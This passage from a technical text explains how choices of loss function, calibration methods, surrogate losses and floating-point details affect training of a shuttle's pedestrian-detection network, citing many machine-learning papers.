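*Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) points out that softmax treats the classes as mutually exclusive, but a road can contain both a parked car and a pedestrian. If the network gives the car a probability of 0.995, the pedestrian gets at most 0.005, which is below the braking threshold. *SIDE* (2025) reports that softmax classifiers tend to put nearly all the probability on one class even when several are present. Even a perfectly trained network would give 0.5 to each of two hazards that are certainly present, the same output as for a single hazard equally likely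 to be either.

When labels can occur together, each needs its own sigmoid. *Deep Patch Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Classification and Discovery* (2017) uses this loss for images that contain several kinds of object:

L = −Σ [y_c log σ(z_c) + (1 − y_c) log(1 − σ(z_c))]

Here y_c is 1 if label c is present and 0 if not, and σ is the sigmoid. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is σ(z_c) − y_c, so a clear view of the car no longer pushes down the pedestrian's logit.

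One network can use both softmax and sigmoid layers. *Multi-Label Classification on Remote-Sensing Images* (2022) describes satellite pictures that each have exactly one of four weather labels and any number of 13 land labels. The model applies a softmax loss to the weather labels and sigmoids to the land labels.

Some evidence goes against the standard advice. *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (2020) cites an experiment with thousands of possible labels in which softmax cross-entropy, applied only to the labels present, worked better than the sigmoid version. The paper suggests that the many absent labels outweighed the few present ones. *sigmoidF1* (2021) calls this softmax approach "pick-all-labels". When this loss is at its minimum, the model outputs each label's probability divided by the expected number of labels in the image. This keeps the labels in the right order,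 which is enough to suggest tags for a photograph. But the shuttle compares a probability with a fixed threshold, so it needs the undivided probability.

Separate sigmoids don't describe how labels occur together. For example, an image might have a 0.4 chance of showing a pedestrian alone, 0.3 of a cyclist alone and 0.3 of both. The most likely combination is a pedestrian alone, yet each label is more likely present than absent, at 0.7 for the pedestrian and 0.6 for the cyclist. *Multi-Label Learning with Stronger Consistency Guarantees* (2024) distinguishes the Hamming loss, which counts wrong labels, from the subset 0/1 loss, which counts any imperfect combination as one failure. In this example, predicting both hazards minimises the expected Hamming loss, while predicting only the pedestrian minimises the expected subset 0/1 loss. For a shuttle that must stop for either, the Hamming loss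 clearly reflects the harm better.

Grades are discrete like classes but ordered like measurements. For example, an output might grade a pedestrian's situation from 1 (standing well clear) to 4 (stepping into the road). If 1 and 4 were equally likely, a model trained with squared error would predict 2.5, a moderate grade for someone who may be about to step out. Softmax cross-entropy is proper but ignores the order. If the true grade is 4, a model that splits its probability evenly between 4 and 3 gets the same loss, 0.69, as one that splits it evenly between 4 and 1.

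Gneiting and Raftery describe how to build a loss from yes/no forecasts at a series of thresholds. For the grades, the thresholds are 2, 3 and 4, and each forecast is the probability that the grade is at least that high. This probability is a sum of the model's softmax probabilities, and the loss is the sum of the three cross-entropies. The model that split its probability evenly between 4 and 3 still has a loss of 0.69, but the one that split it evenly between 4 and 1 has a loss of 2.08. The makers can also give extra weight to the threshold at which the shuttle brakes.

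### Counts and times

For a count, such as the number of people in the braking zone, an exponential output layer, ŷ = e^z, keeps the prediction positive. The Poisson loss, one of a family that Gneiting discusses, is

L(y, ŷ) = y log(y/ŷ) − y + ŷ

where the first term is zero if y is zero. The slope of its expected value is 1 − E[y]/ŷ, so the target quantity is the mean. Squared error has the same target but judges errors differently. It assigns a loss of 4 both to predicting 4 people when there are 2 and to predicting 52 when there are 50. The Poisson loss assigns 0.61 to the first and 0.04 to the second, which suits data where large counts naturally vary more.

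A mean count of people is a poor basis for braking because it doesn't determine the chance that anyone is there. A mean of 0.3 could come from one person in 30% of frames or three people in 10% of them. If the decision depends on whether the zone is empty, the network needs a yes/no output for that.

Times to an event bring a further difficulty, since recordings often stop before the event happens. Suppose the shuttle has halted and the network estimates how long a pedestrian will take to leave the zone. It can divide time into half-second intervals and output, for each interval k, the probability h_k that the person leaves during it, given that they were still there at its start. The loss is

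L = −Σ [e_k log h_k + (1 − e_k) log(1 − h_k)]

where e_k is 1 in the interval when the person leaves and 0 before that. The sum runs over the intervals that the camera recorded, so a recording that ends early still contributes. The probability that the person remains after k intervals is the product of the (1 − h) terms up to k.

When a recording ends before an event happens, the common shortcuts discard the fact that it had not happened by then. Suppose one pedestrian leaves the road after 2 seconds, another leaves after 4, and a third is still there when their recording ends at 3 seconds. If people are equally likely to leave at any moment, the best estimate of the mean time is the total observed time divided by the number of departures, or 9/2 = 4.5 seconds. Dropping the third person gives 3 seconds, and so does treating the end of their recording as a departure. Software that used the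 3-second estimate would predict a clear road too soon.

Gneiting also examines a loss that Henderson, Jones and Stare proposed for survival times. It is 0 if the true time is within a factor of two of the prediction and 1 otherwise. The best prediction under this loss is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the factor-of-four range most likely to contain the true time. The loss could serve as a metric for people who think in rough multiples, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so it is unsuitable for gradient-based training.

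### A value with its own uncertainty

The distance output could also come with an estimate of its own error. The network then outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, which a function such as the exponential keeps positive, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the normal density:

L = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A larger σ reduces the penalty for a given error but increases the first term, so the model can't keep its loss low by always predicting a large σ. The expected loss is lowest at the true mean and variance even if the distribution isn't normal, but the software may then treat the distribution as normal. For the five distances, the mean is 20 metres and σ is 14.1, so the matching normal distribution has a 0.1 quantile of 1.9 metres instead of 10, and 8% of its probability lies on negative distances. The pinball loss doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, and the makers can train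 the model to predict several quantiles together by adding their pinball losses.

A homemade alternative can reward the model for understating its uncertainty. For example, if the loss is the squared error plus the stated variance, added as a penalty for vagueness, the model can always lower it by stating a variance of zero. Gneiting and Raftery show that a published criterion of this form is improper for that reason.

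Gneiting and Raftery also tested the effect of improper scores on real forecasts of air pressure, using 16,015 records from the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came from five weather simulations whose spread was too small, with a typical error 1.55 times the typical spread. They multiplied the spread by a range of factors and found which factor gave the best result under each score. Under four proper scores, the best factors ranged from 1.62 to 2.41, which widened the spread as needed. The best factor was 0.05 under the linear score and 0.02 under a similar improper score. Choosing the factor by either improper score would have left almost no spread in forecasts that were already overconfident.

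One of the proper scores was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For a normal forecast, written as a loss with z = (y − μ)/σ, it is

L = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The result is in metres when y is, and it reduces to absolute error if the forecast has no spread. A distant outlier adds to it in proportion to the error and not its square, so it may suit the hedge example better than the log loss.

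Some components output an interval, such as a range that should contain the true distance 95% of the time. Checking how often the interval contains the true value and how wide it is on average is not enough to judge it. In another simulation by Gneiting and Raftery, three methods all achieved about 95% coverage over 100,000 forecasts, but the intervals from the method with the narrowest average width shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. Their interval score adds 2/α times the size of any miss to the width, where α = 0.05 for a 95% interval, so lower scores are better. That method scored 10.64, worse than the standard method's 9.55.

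### Why a proper loss does not guarantee calibration

The proof for cross-entropy lets q take any value in each frame independently and averages the loss over the true probability p. A trained network meets neither condition, because its outputs share parameters and its training data are finite.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "folklore belief" that minimising a proper loss produces calibrated probabilities. Its counterexample uses logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a straight-line function of the input. One class has inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 both classes are equally likely, so the true probability is 0.5 throughout. The fitted sigmoid slopes upwards to separate the outer regions, so its output rises from about 0.19 to 0.81 across the overlap. A model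 that always output 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher cross-entropy.

They point out that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs could lower its expected loss. If a model is miscalibrated, replacing each output with the frequency observed at that output would lower the loss. Deep networks can usually represent simple corrections of this kind in a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect thorough training to find them. They think this probably explains why many recent networks are well calibrated, but they don't claim to have proved it for any particular network.

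But the condition applies to new data, and training uses only the recordings. Each recorded frame has one label, 0 or 1. A network large enough to memorise the frames can lower its training loss by pushing every output towards its label, even for frames that were ambiguous. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small training sets almost perfectly. A shuttle company with a few months of campus recordings may well be in the same position.

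*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses an older result to separate the two problems. The expected value of a proper loss equals a calibration error plus a refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. Suppose pedestrians are present in 2% of the frames to which the network gives 0.005. The average cross-entropy on those frames is 0.111, of which 0.098 is refinement error and 0.013 is calibration error. The small calibration error changes the decision, because the shuttle drives on when the output is 0.005 but should brake when the probability is 0.02.

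Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error while training an image classifier and found that they reached their minima at different times. Stopping when the validation loss (the loss on data kept out of training) is lowest is therefore a compromise that minimizes neither. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) also finds that calibration error rises and falls during training, closely following the curvature of the training objective. Berta and colleagues recommend stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting calibration afterwards. Their preferred correction, temperature scaling, multiplies the logits by a single number β fitted on held-out data, so the pedestrian output q becomes σ(βz). If β is positive, the frames stay in the same order, so the correction can't damage refinement.

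*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports that existing calibration methods may improve calibration while making refinement worse. In the extreme case, with pedestrians in 5% of frames, a component that output 0.05 for every frame would be perfectly calibrated, but the shuttle would never move. Temperature scaling has a different limitation, since its single parameter, β, has to correct the whole range of outputs. Most frames on a quiet campus are obviously empty, so β can fit them well and still leave the probabilities near 0.01 wrong.

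## Making the loss trainable

The shuttle's makers can't train on the number of wrong braking decisions, because that count has zero slope nearly everywhere. The braking threshold of 1/101 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6. For a frame that shows a pedestrian, the number of misses is one below that logit and zero above it, and the slope is undefined at the jump. Backpropagation multiplies the zero slope by the other slopes in the network, so the gradient is zero and the parameters don't change.

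The slope of absolute error is also undefined at one point, where the prediction equals the true distance. But the slope is −1 everywhere below that point and +1 everywhere above it, so each step still moves the prediction in the right direction. An isolated kink like this does little harm, but a loss fails when it is flat across predictions that are badly wrong.

### Slopes at a kink

Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. Networks often have many kinks because their layers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which has a kink at t = 0. People often argue that these kinks don't matter because an input almost never lands exactly on one.

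Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*, show that the argument has a gap, because one part of a program can send a whole range of inputs to the same kink in the next part. In their simplest example, the first function outputs 1/2 for every input and the second has its only kink at 1/2. They then prove that automatic differentiation gives the true slope at almost all inputs for functions made of smooth pieces with suitably smooth boundaries, which include nearly everything in current deep learning.

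Automatic differentiation correctly computes the slope of the count of wrong decisions as zero. A training program can therefore run without an error message even when its loss is not trainable.

*A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) points out that automatic differentiation works on programs, and two programs for the same function can give different slopes. ReLU(−t) + t equals ReLU(t) for every t, but at t = 0 TensorFlow gives a slope of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Their difference is always zero, yet its computed slope at t = 0 is 1. Subtracting this difference from t still gives t, but the computed slope at 0 is now 0. Gradient descent that started there would stop even though the true slope is 1.

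Bolte and Pauwels proved that SGD avoids such false stopping points for almost every starting point and almost every scaling of the learning rate. They assume that the learning rate shrinks towards zero, that the parameters stay bounded and that the training objective is continuous, so the proof does not cover losses with jumps.

Both proofs treat parameters as real numbers, but computers store only finitely many values, so a result that holds for "almost all" real numbers could fail at every value a computer can store. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives an example of a program whose computed slope is wrong at all of these values. It also proves that automatic differentiation is exact wherever a slope exists, for networks in which every neuron has its own bias (an added constant). In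 these networks, the share of parameter settings without a slope is at most the number of kinks divided by the number of storable values. With a million ReLUs and 32-bit numbers, that bound is about 1 in 4,300. Convolutional layers, which many camera networks use, share their biases across the image, so their guarantee is weaker.

Experiments are less reassuring. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) tried different values for the slope of ReLU at zero. At 32-bit precision, the choice changed the output of backpropagation considerably about half the time. This may be more often than 1 in 4,300 because that figure counts all parameter settings equally and applies to one input at a time, while a training step processes a whole batch. The shuttle's makers can keep the PyTorch and TensorFlow default of 0, since it seemed to work best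 with plain SGD and Adam made the choice matter less.

Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, prove that a network on a real computer can combine arbitrary outputs with arbitrary computed gradients with respect to its inputs. A network can therefore have correct outputs and wrong gradients. This is one reason to run a gradient check, which compares computed slopes with measured ones.

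### Surrogates for a yes/no decision

A surrogate is a trainable loss that engineers use in place of the loss they want to minimise. It is consistent if minimising it also minimises that loss, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function.

For a yes/no decision, let y be +1 if a pedestrian is in the zone and −1 if not, and let the decision be "pedestrian" when the model's score f is above zero. The margin, m = yf, is positive when the decision is right. The zero-one loss is 1 if m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. A margin loss φ(m) replaces this step with a function whose slope can be used for training. Cross-entropy with a sigmoid output is a margin loss, because −log σ(yf) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

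A margin loss is convex if its slope never decreases as m rises. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows that such a loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at m = 0, with a negative slope there. The paper calls losses that meet this condition "classification-calibrated", a term unrelated to the calibration of probabilities.

One half of the proof takes a few lines. If the true probability of a pedestrian is p, the expected loss of a score f is

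C(f) = p φ(f) + (1 − p) φ(−f)

and its slope at f = 0 is

C′(0) = (2p − 1) φ′(0)

If p is above one half and φ′(0) is negative, then C′(0) is negative, so scores just above zero have a lower expected loss than zero does. Because C is convex, every score below zero has a higher expected loss than zero does. The best score is therefore positive, which is the right decision. If p is below one half, the same argument shows that the best score is negative.

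The other half of the theorem rules out an easy mistake. Suppose an engineer takes the exponential loss, e^(−m), and doubles the exponent for wrong decisions, so that φ(m) = e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0. The loss is still convex and decreasing, but it has a kink at m = 0, where its slope changes from −2 to −1. At p = 0.4, the expected loss increases at a rate of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 as the score rises from zero, and at a rate of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 as the score falls from zero. The best score is therefore exactly zero, although the zone is more likely to be empty. Bartlett and colleagues use this loss as a counterexample, and it gives a score of zero for every probability from 1/3 to 2/3. Automatic differentiation can handle the kink, but the minimum is in the wrong place. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), meets the theorem's condition because its kink is at m = 1.

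For each loss, Bartlett and colleagues also derive how far, at most, a model's error rate can be above the lowest achievable rate, given how far the model's expected surrogate loss is above the minimum. The last column below shows this maximum gap for an expected surrogate loss 0.01 above the minimum.

| Surrogate | Formula | Best score at probability p | Largest excess error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
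| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | +1 or −1 | 0.01 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | 2p − 1 | 0.10 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.14 |
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + e^(−m)) | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.14 |

The hinge loss has the best guarantee, but it doesn't suit the shuttle as it stands. The score that minimizes the expected loss is −1 whether the probability of a pedestrian is 0.05 or 0.00001, so no threshold applied afterwards could make the shuttle brake in the first case and drive on in the second. The theorem assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, which puts the threshold at one half. To use the hinge loss with a threshold of 1/101, the makers would have to weight the two kinds of error during training, whereas with cross-entropy they can apply any threshold afterwards.

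Any consistent margin loss, multiplied by a suitable constant, is never lower than the zero-one loss. For cross-entropy the constant is 1/log 2, so the share of wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.5 is at most the average loss divided by log 2, or about 0.69. This bound limits a model's error rate, but a model with a lower bound can still make more errors. For the two models compared earlier on a pair of pedestrian frames, the bound is 74% for A, which missed neither pedestrian, and 58% for B, which missed one.

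### Several classes and limited models

Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, warn that a consistent method for two classes can lose its consistency when someone extends it to more. A popular extension of the hinge loss, by Crammer and Singer, is an example. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency vs. Realizable H-Consistency*, write it as

L = max(0, 1 − h_y + max h_z)

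where h_y is the score of the correct class and the inner maximum covers all the other classes. Suppose an obstacle is a pedestrian with probability 0.4, a parked car with 0.3 and a cyclist with 0.3. If all three scores are equal, the loss is 1 whatever the obstacle is. If the pedestrian's score is ahead by 1, the loss is 0 when the obstacle is a pedestrian and 2 when it isn't, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Equal scores are therefore better, and in fact they are the best possible. A perfectly trained model would treat the three classes as tied, although a pedestrian is the most likely. The same happens whenever no class has a probability above one half. Softmax cross-entropy doesn't have this problem.

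However, an inconsistent loss can sometimes work better. Long and Servedio also tested the two kinds of loss on data that a linear model could classify perfectly. On some of these data sources, the Crammer–Singer loss produced classifiers whose expected error approached zero, while a consistent loss did significantly worse. This happens because consistency applies to models that can represent any function, and a linear model cannot.

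A model with one parameter shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 60% of frames contain a pedestrian and have input x = 1, while the other 40% are empty and have x = 5. The model's score is θx. If θ is positive, the model reports a pedestrian in every frame and is wrong 40% of the time. If θ is negative, it never reports one and is wrong 60% of the time. Minimizing cross-entropy gives a negative θ, about −0.3, because each empty frame has a larger input and so more influence on the slope of the loss. With the same loss, a more flexible model would separate the two kinds of frame without error.

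*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) develops H-consistency bounds, which are guarantees that take the set of available models into account. They limit a trained model's excess error over the best model in the set, based on its excess surrogate loss. They also include a correction for what the set cannot achieve, called the minimisability gap, which has to be large in the example above. Zhong proved that for smooth surrogates the bound grows like the square root of the excess surrogate loss when that excess is small, as the 0.10 and 0.14 in the table do. Halving the guaranteed excess error therefore requires cutting the excess surrogate loss to a quarter.

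The 2023 bounds of Mao, Mohri and Zhong assume that the set of models treats all classes alike and can give each class any real number as a score. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) makes the same assumption for some of its results. A network with clipped logits doesn't satisfy this assumption, but Zhong has since extended the theory to bounded scores. He also proved that, under mild assumptions, training on the worst-case value of a convex loss has no useful guarantee of this kind. This matters if the system must decide correctly under every small disturbance of the image.

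We cannot use any of the bounds to certify the shuttle's network, because nobody knows how far its expected loss is from the lowest possible. The bounds are more useful for rejecting candidate losses. A loss that gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model needs strong experimental evidence in its favour.

### Boxes and masks

The shuttle's makers may also want the network to draw a bounding box around each pedestrian. The usual measure of how well a predicted box matches the true one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. If two 2-by-2 boxes sit side by side, the IoU is 0 whether the gap between them is one unit or four, so its slope is also 0. Training on 1 − IoU then can't move the predicted box towards the pedestrian.

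Generalised IoU adds a penalty for the empty space in the smallest box that encloses both:

GIoU = IoU − (C − U)/C

where C is the area of the enclosing box and U is the area of the union. With a gap of one unit, C is 5 × 2 = 10 and U is 8, so GIoU is −0.2. With a gap of four, C is 16 and GIoU is −0.5. A loss of 1 − GIoU therefore falls from 1.5 to 1.2 as the box moves closer. Its slope is steeper for near boxes than for far ones, at 0.16 per unit for a gap of one and about 0.06 for a gap of four.

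The loss still has a flat region. If the predicted box lies entirely inside the true one, the enclosing box is the true box and the penalty is zero. A 1-by-1 box scores 0.25 wherever it sits inside a 2-by-2 box, so the loss can enlarge the predicted box but can't centre it. Elharrouss and colleagues list further variants, including Efficient IoU and Complete IoU, which adds a term for the distance between the centres.

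Neither IoU nor its generalised form distinguishes a box that is too small from one that is too large. A box that covers half of a pedestrian and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a box that covers the whole pedestrian and an equal area of empty road. For a shuttle that has to stop before it reaches the person, the larger box is much safer. Some safety losses therefore add a term for covering the whole object.

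Some networks label every pixel instead. Dice is a common measure for these masks:

Dice = 2 × shared pixels / (predicted pixels + true pixels)

If a network misses 5 pixels of a 10-pixel pedestrian, Dice is 10/15, or 0.67. If it misses 5 pixels of a 1,000-pixel pedestrian, Dice is 1990/1995, or 0.997. A loss averaged over pixels would treat the two errors alike. Dice's extra weight on small objects helps the network detect a pedestrian who is mostly hidden behind a hedge. But an adult who looks small is usually far away, and detecting that person matters less than detecting someone right in front of the shuttle.

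Counting pixels is as flat as counting misses, so training uses a "soft" version with each pixel's predicted probability in place of a yes or no:

L = 1 − (2 Σ q g + ε) / (Σ q + Σ g + ε)

Here q is the prediction for a pixel, and g is 1 if the pixel belongs to a pedestrian and 0 if not. Without the small constant ε, the loss for a frame with no pedestrian would be 1 for a false alarm of any size, so training could not reduce false alarms in such frames. With no false alarm, the loss would be 0/0.

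Outputting the true probability doesn't generally minimize the expected soft Dice loss. For an image with a single pixel that belongs to a pedestrian with probability p, and with ε set to 1, the expected loss is p/2 for an output of 0 and (1 − p)/2 for an output of 1. No output in between does better than the better of these two. The best output is therefore 0 for any p below one half, which is the same flaw that absolute error has. Adding cross-entropy with equal weight helps only partly. The best output for this pixel is then about 0.38 when p is 0.4, but only about 0.005 when p is 0.01. Halving such a small probability hardly matters at a threshold of one half, but at the shuttle's lower braking threshold it would make the shuttle drive on when it should brake. If the braking software needs a probability, a separate output trained with a proper loss should provide it.

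### Estimating a slope where there is none

When developers need to train through a decision that has no useful gradient and no good surrogate, they can replace it with a smooth approximation, keep it but substitute a made-up gradient during backpropagation, or estimate a gradient from random trials.

The first method, smoothing, replaces the jump with a sigmoid. A missed pedestrian then counts as σ((t − z)/T), where z is the logit, t is the threshold and T sets how gradually the sigmoid rises. If a pedestrian's logit is 5 below the threshold, the magnitude of the gradient is 0.039 with T = 5, 0.0066 with T = 1, and about 2 × 10⁻²¹, effectively zero, with T = 0.1. A large T gives a usable gradient but makes the count less accurate. With T = 5, a detected pedestrian whose logit is 5 above the threshold still counts as 0.27 of a miss. Engineers often start with a large T and reduce it during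 training.

A smoothed count of this kind can be consistent without being convex, as Bartlett and colleagues show for the sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(km). But the loss is nearly flat for the worst errors, so a network can get stuck on them long before consistency matters. Cross-entropy still has a slope close to −1 for a badly missed pedestrian.

The second method, the straight-through estimate, uses a hard decision b, either 0 or 1, to compute the loss, but treats the slope of b with respect to the logit as 1 when computing the gradient. This estimate is biased because the true slope is zero. Suppose a frame has a 40% chance of showing a pedestrian, the decision threshold is a logit of 0, and the loss is (b − y)², where y is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for an empty zone. If the logit is negative, b is 0 and the average computed slope is 2(0 − 0.4) = −0.8, so training raises the logit. If the logit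 is positive, b is 1 and the average slope is 2(1 − 0.4) = 1.2, so training lowers it. The logit therefore stays near zero and the decision keeps flipping, although 0 is the better answer. The margin loss 2 max(0, −m) has the same slopes. It has a kink at zero and fails the test of Bartlett and colleagues.

The third method has the program choose at random and learn from the resulting loss. Suppose a pedestrian is in the zone, and the program brakes with probability q = σ(z). Braking has a loss of 1 and driving on has a loss of 100, so the expected loss is q + 100(1 − q), which changes smoothly with z. After each random choice, the program multiplies the loss by 1 − q if it braked or by −q if it drove on. On average, this product equals the slope of the expected loss with respect to z, so it is an unbiased estimate of that slope. Policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning use the same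 idea.

The drawback is that the estimate has high variance. At q = 0.99, the true slope is −0.98, but the estimate is 0.01 in 99 trials out of 100 and −99 in the remaining one. Its standard deviation is about 10, so the makers would have to average 100 trials to bring the typical error down to the size of the slope. With only two possible actions, they can differentiate the expected cost directly instead of sampling. Sampling is worthwhile when the cost comes from a simulator that they can run but not differentiate. With either method, q becomes a rule for acting and no longer estimates the probability of a pedestrian.

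More specialised methods exist for choosing among many combinations. In *Exploring End-to-end Differentiable Neural Charged Particle Tracking*, Kortus, Keidel and Gauger (2024) reconstructed the paths of protons that a scanner sends through a patient. Their network scores possible links between detector layers, and a conventional algorithm then picks the best set of links. Since small changes in the scores rarely alter the set, the researchers ran the algorithm again with shifted scores and used the difference between the two results as a slope. This worked as well as or better than training on the scores alone. But networks with different random starting points or training methods disagreed substantially about individual paths, which could affect the medical image unpredictably. The size of the shift also affected this instability, and the researchers recommend a small shift.

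Clarke and Stellato (2025), in *Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization*, found a convex surrogate for a similar problem. Their network predicts costs ĉ for a planning program, which then picks the plan x that looks cheapest. The loss they mean is the extra true cost of that plan compared with the best one, x*, and it is often flat with jumps. They train on

L(ĉ) = max over x of [g(x) − g(x*) − ĉ·(x − x*)]

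where g is a function, such as the true cost, that is lowest at x*. This loss is zero when the predicted costs put every other plan behind x* by at least its true disadvantage, and the program then picks an optimal plan. The price is computation, because each evaluation involves solving a planning problem that may be large.

### When the arithmetic fails

A loss with mathematically good slopes can still fail in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a frame labelled empty gets a logit of 20, perhaps because the label is wrong. The correct cross-entropy is very close to 20, but in 32-bit arithmetic σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, so a program that computes −log(1 − σ(20)) takes the logarithm of zero and gets infinity. During backpropagation, it multiplies an infinite slope by a zero slope and gets NaN, the value for an undefined result. The update then turns the parameters into NaN, so a single frame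 makes the model unusable.

A common repair is to clip the probability, for example to between 10⁻⁷ and 1 − 10⁻⁷. This stops the crash, but the loss is now flat outside those limits, so the network learns nothing from its most confident errors. It is better to compute the loss from the logit. With y = 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for an empty zone,

L = max(z, 0) − zy + log(1 + e^(−|z|))

The exponential in this formula cannot exceed 1. For the frame above, the formula gives the correct loss and slope, 20 and 1.

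Softmax needs a similar rearrangement, because e^z is too large for a 32-bit number once z passes about 88. In the common 16-bit format, the limit is about 11. The log-sum-exp formula subtracts the largest logit M first:

log Σ exp(z_j) = M + log Σ exp(z_j − M)

For logits of 100, 98 and 0, the direct calculation overflows, while the rearranged one gives 100 + log(1 + 0.135 + 0) ≈ 100.13. The major libraries have built-in losses that take logits and apply these formulas.

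With these built-in losses, an engineer can also apply the sigmoid twice by mistake. This happens if the network already ends in a sigmoid and its output q is passed to a loss that expects a logit. Since q lies between 0 and 1, the second sigmoid can only produce values between 0.5 and 0.73. Training then pushes q to 0 for every frame in which the true probability of a pedestrian is below one half, so the shuttle would drive on even when that probability is 40%. The program gives no error message, and the loss still falls during training.

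Perfect predictions can also cause numerical errors in training. If the network predicts a pedestrian's position on the ground, a natural loss is the straight-line distance from the true position, which involves a square root. Lee, Yu and colleagues report that PyTorch and TensorFlow give the square root an infinite slope at zero. When the prediction is exactly right, the program multiplies this slope by zero and gets NaN. Adding a small constant under the root prevents this. Using √(d² + 0.0001), where d is the distance in metres, changes the loss by at most a centimetre.

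Low precision can also remove a slope without any warning. Many teams train with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but few digits, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Suppose a softmax has two classes, "empty" and "pedestrian", and the logit for the correct class, "empty", is higher by 6. With the larger exponential scaled to 1, the sum of exponentials is 1.0025, which rounds to 1. The computed probability of "empty" is then exactly 1, so its loss and the slope for its logit are both 0, even though the model's exact probability of "pedestrian" is about 1 in 400. The same happens at a logit gap of about 8 in float16, which has more digits, and about 17 in 32-bit numbers.

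For a photo classifier this hardly matters, since it already classifies the frame correctly. The shuttle has to tell a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001, so its training depends on small slopes from frames where the network is already nearly certain. Its makers can run most of the network in 16 bits but should convert the logits to 32 bits before computing the softmax and the loss. They should also read the pedestrian probability directly instead of subtracting the probability of an empty zone from 1. Just below 1, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so the subtraction could give 0.0078 or 0.0117 but nothing in between, and the braking threshold of 0.0099 lies in that gap.

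## How the loss changes the course of training

A loss with correct slopes can still train a network badly if those slopes are the wrong size. SGD moves the parameters according to the average slope over a batch, so the slope of the loss at the model's output determines how much each example affects the parameters compared with the others. The examples with the most effect shape the result because training stops after a limited number of steps and networks can't fit everything. With unlimited data, time and model capacity, two losses with the same target quantity would lead to the same predictions. Raymond classes the loss as a "procedural bias", meaning that it affects the order in which training searches through possible models and which model it ends with.

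### Confident mistakes

Suppose a frame shows a pedestrian, so y = 1, but the shuttle's network gives it a logit of −5 and therefore a probability q of 0.0067. The makers could train on cross-entropy or on squared error, which we halve here to remove a factor of 2. Both losses are proper, but their slopes with respect to the logit are very different:

cross-entropy: q − y = −0.993

half the squared error: (q − y) × q(1 − q) = −0.0066

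At a logit of −5, the gradient of cross-entropy is 150 times as large as that of squared error. The squared-error gradient has an extra factor, q(1 − q), which is the slope of the sigmoid and is close to zero at −5. Engineers call this saturation, and it means that squared error corrects the most confident mistakes least. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because the slope of −log q is −1/q, which cancels the small q. At a logit of −10, the ratio between the two gradients is about 22,000.

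If training could move this one logit directly, with a learning rate of 0.1, cross-entropy would raise it to zero in about 60 steps and squared error would take about 1,660. Raising the learning rate is a poor way to speed up squared error because it would also enlarge the steps for all the frames that are not saturated.

The contrast also appears with many classes. In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed a linear softmax classifier that starts by giving each of K classes the same probability. They calculated how long the classifier must train before it gives a class a probability of one half when that class is present. This time is roughly proportional to log K divided by the class's share of the data with cross-entropy, and to K divided by that share with squared error on the softmax outputs. For 1,000 classes, training with squared error is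 about 130 times slower according to their formulas. The formulas assume that all examples of a class are identical, which is never true of camera data.

### Outliers

A distance output has no sigmoid to saturate, so the slope depends only on the error, e = ŷ − y. The usual worry is the opposite one, that a single bad example pulls too hard. The Huber loss limits this pull by switching from a squared to a linear penalty at a chosen error δ:

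L = ½e² if |e| ≤ δ, and δ(|e| − ½δ) if |e| > δ

Suppose a batch contains nine frames with errors of 0.5 metres and one with an error of 30 metres, because the laser missed the pedestrian and measured the wall behind.

| Loss | Pull of a 0.5 m error | Pull of the 30 m error | Bad frame's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 0.5 | 30 | 87% |
| Huber, δ = 5 m | 0.5 | 5 | 53% |
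| Huber, δ = 1 m | 0.5 | 1 | 18% |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 10% |

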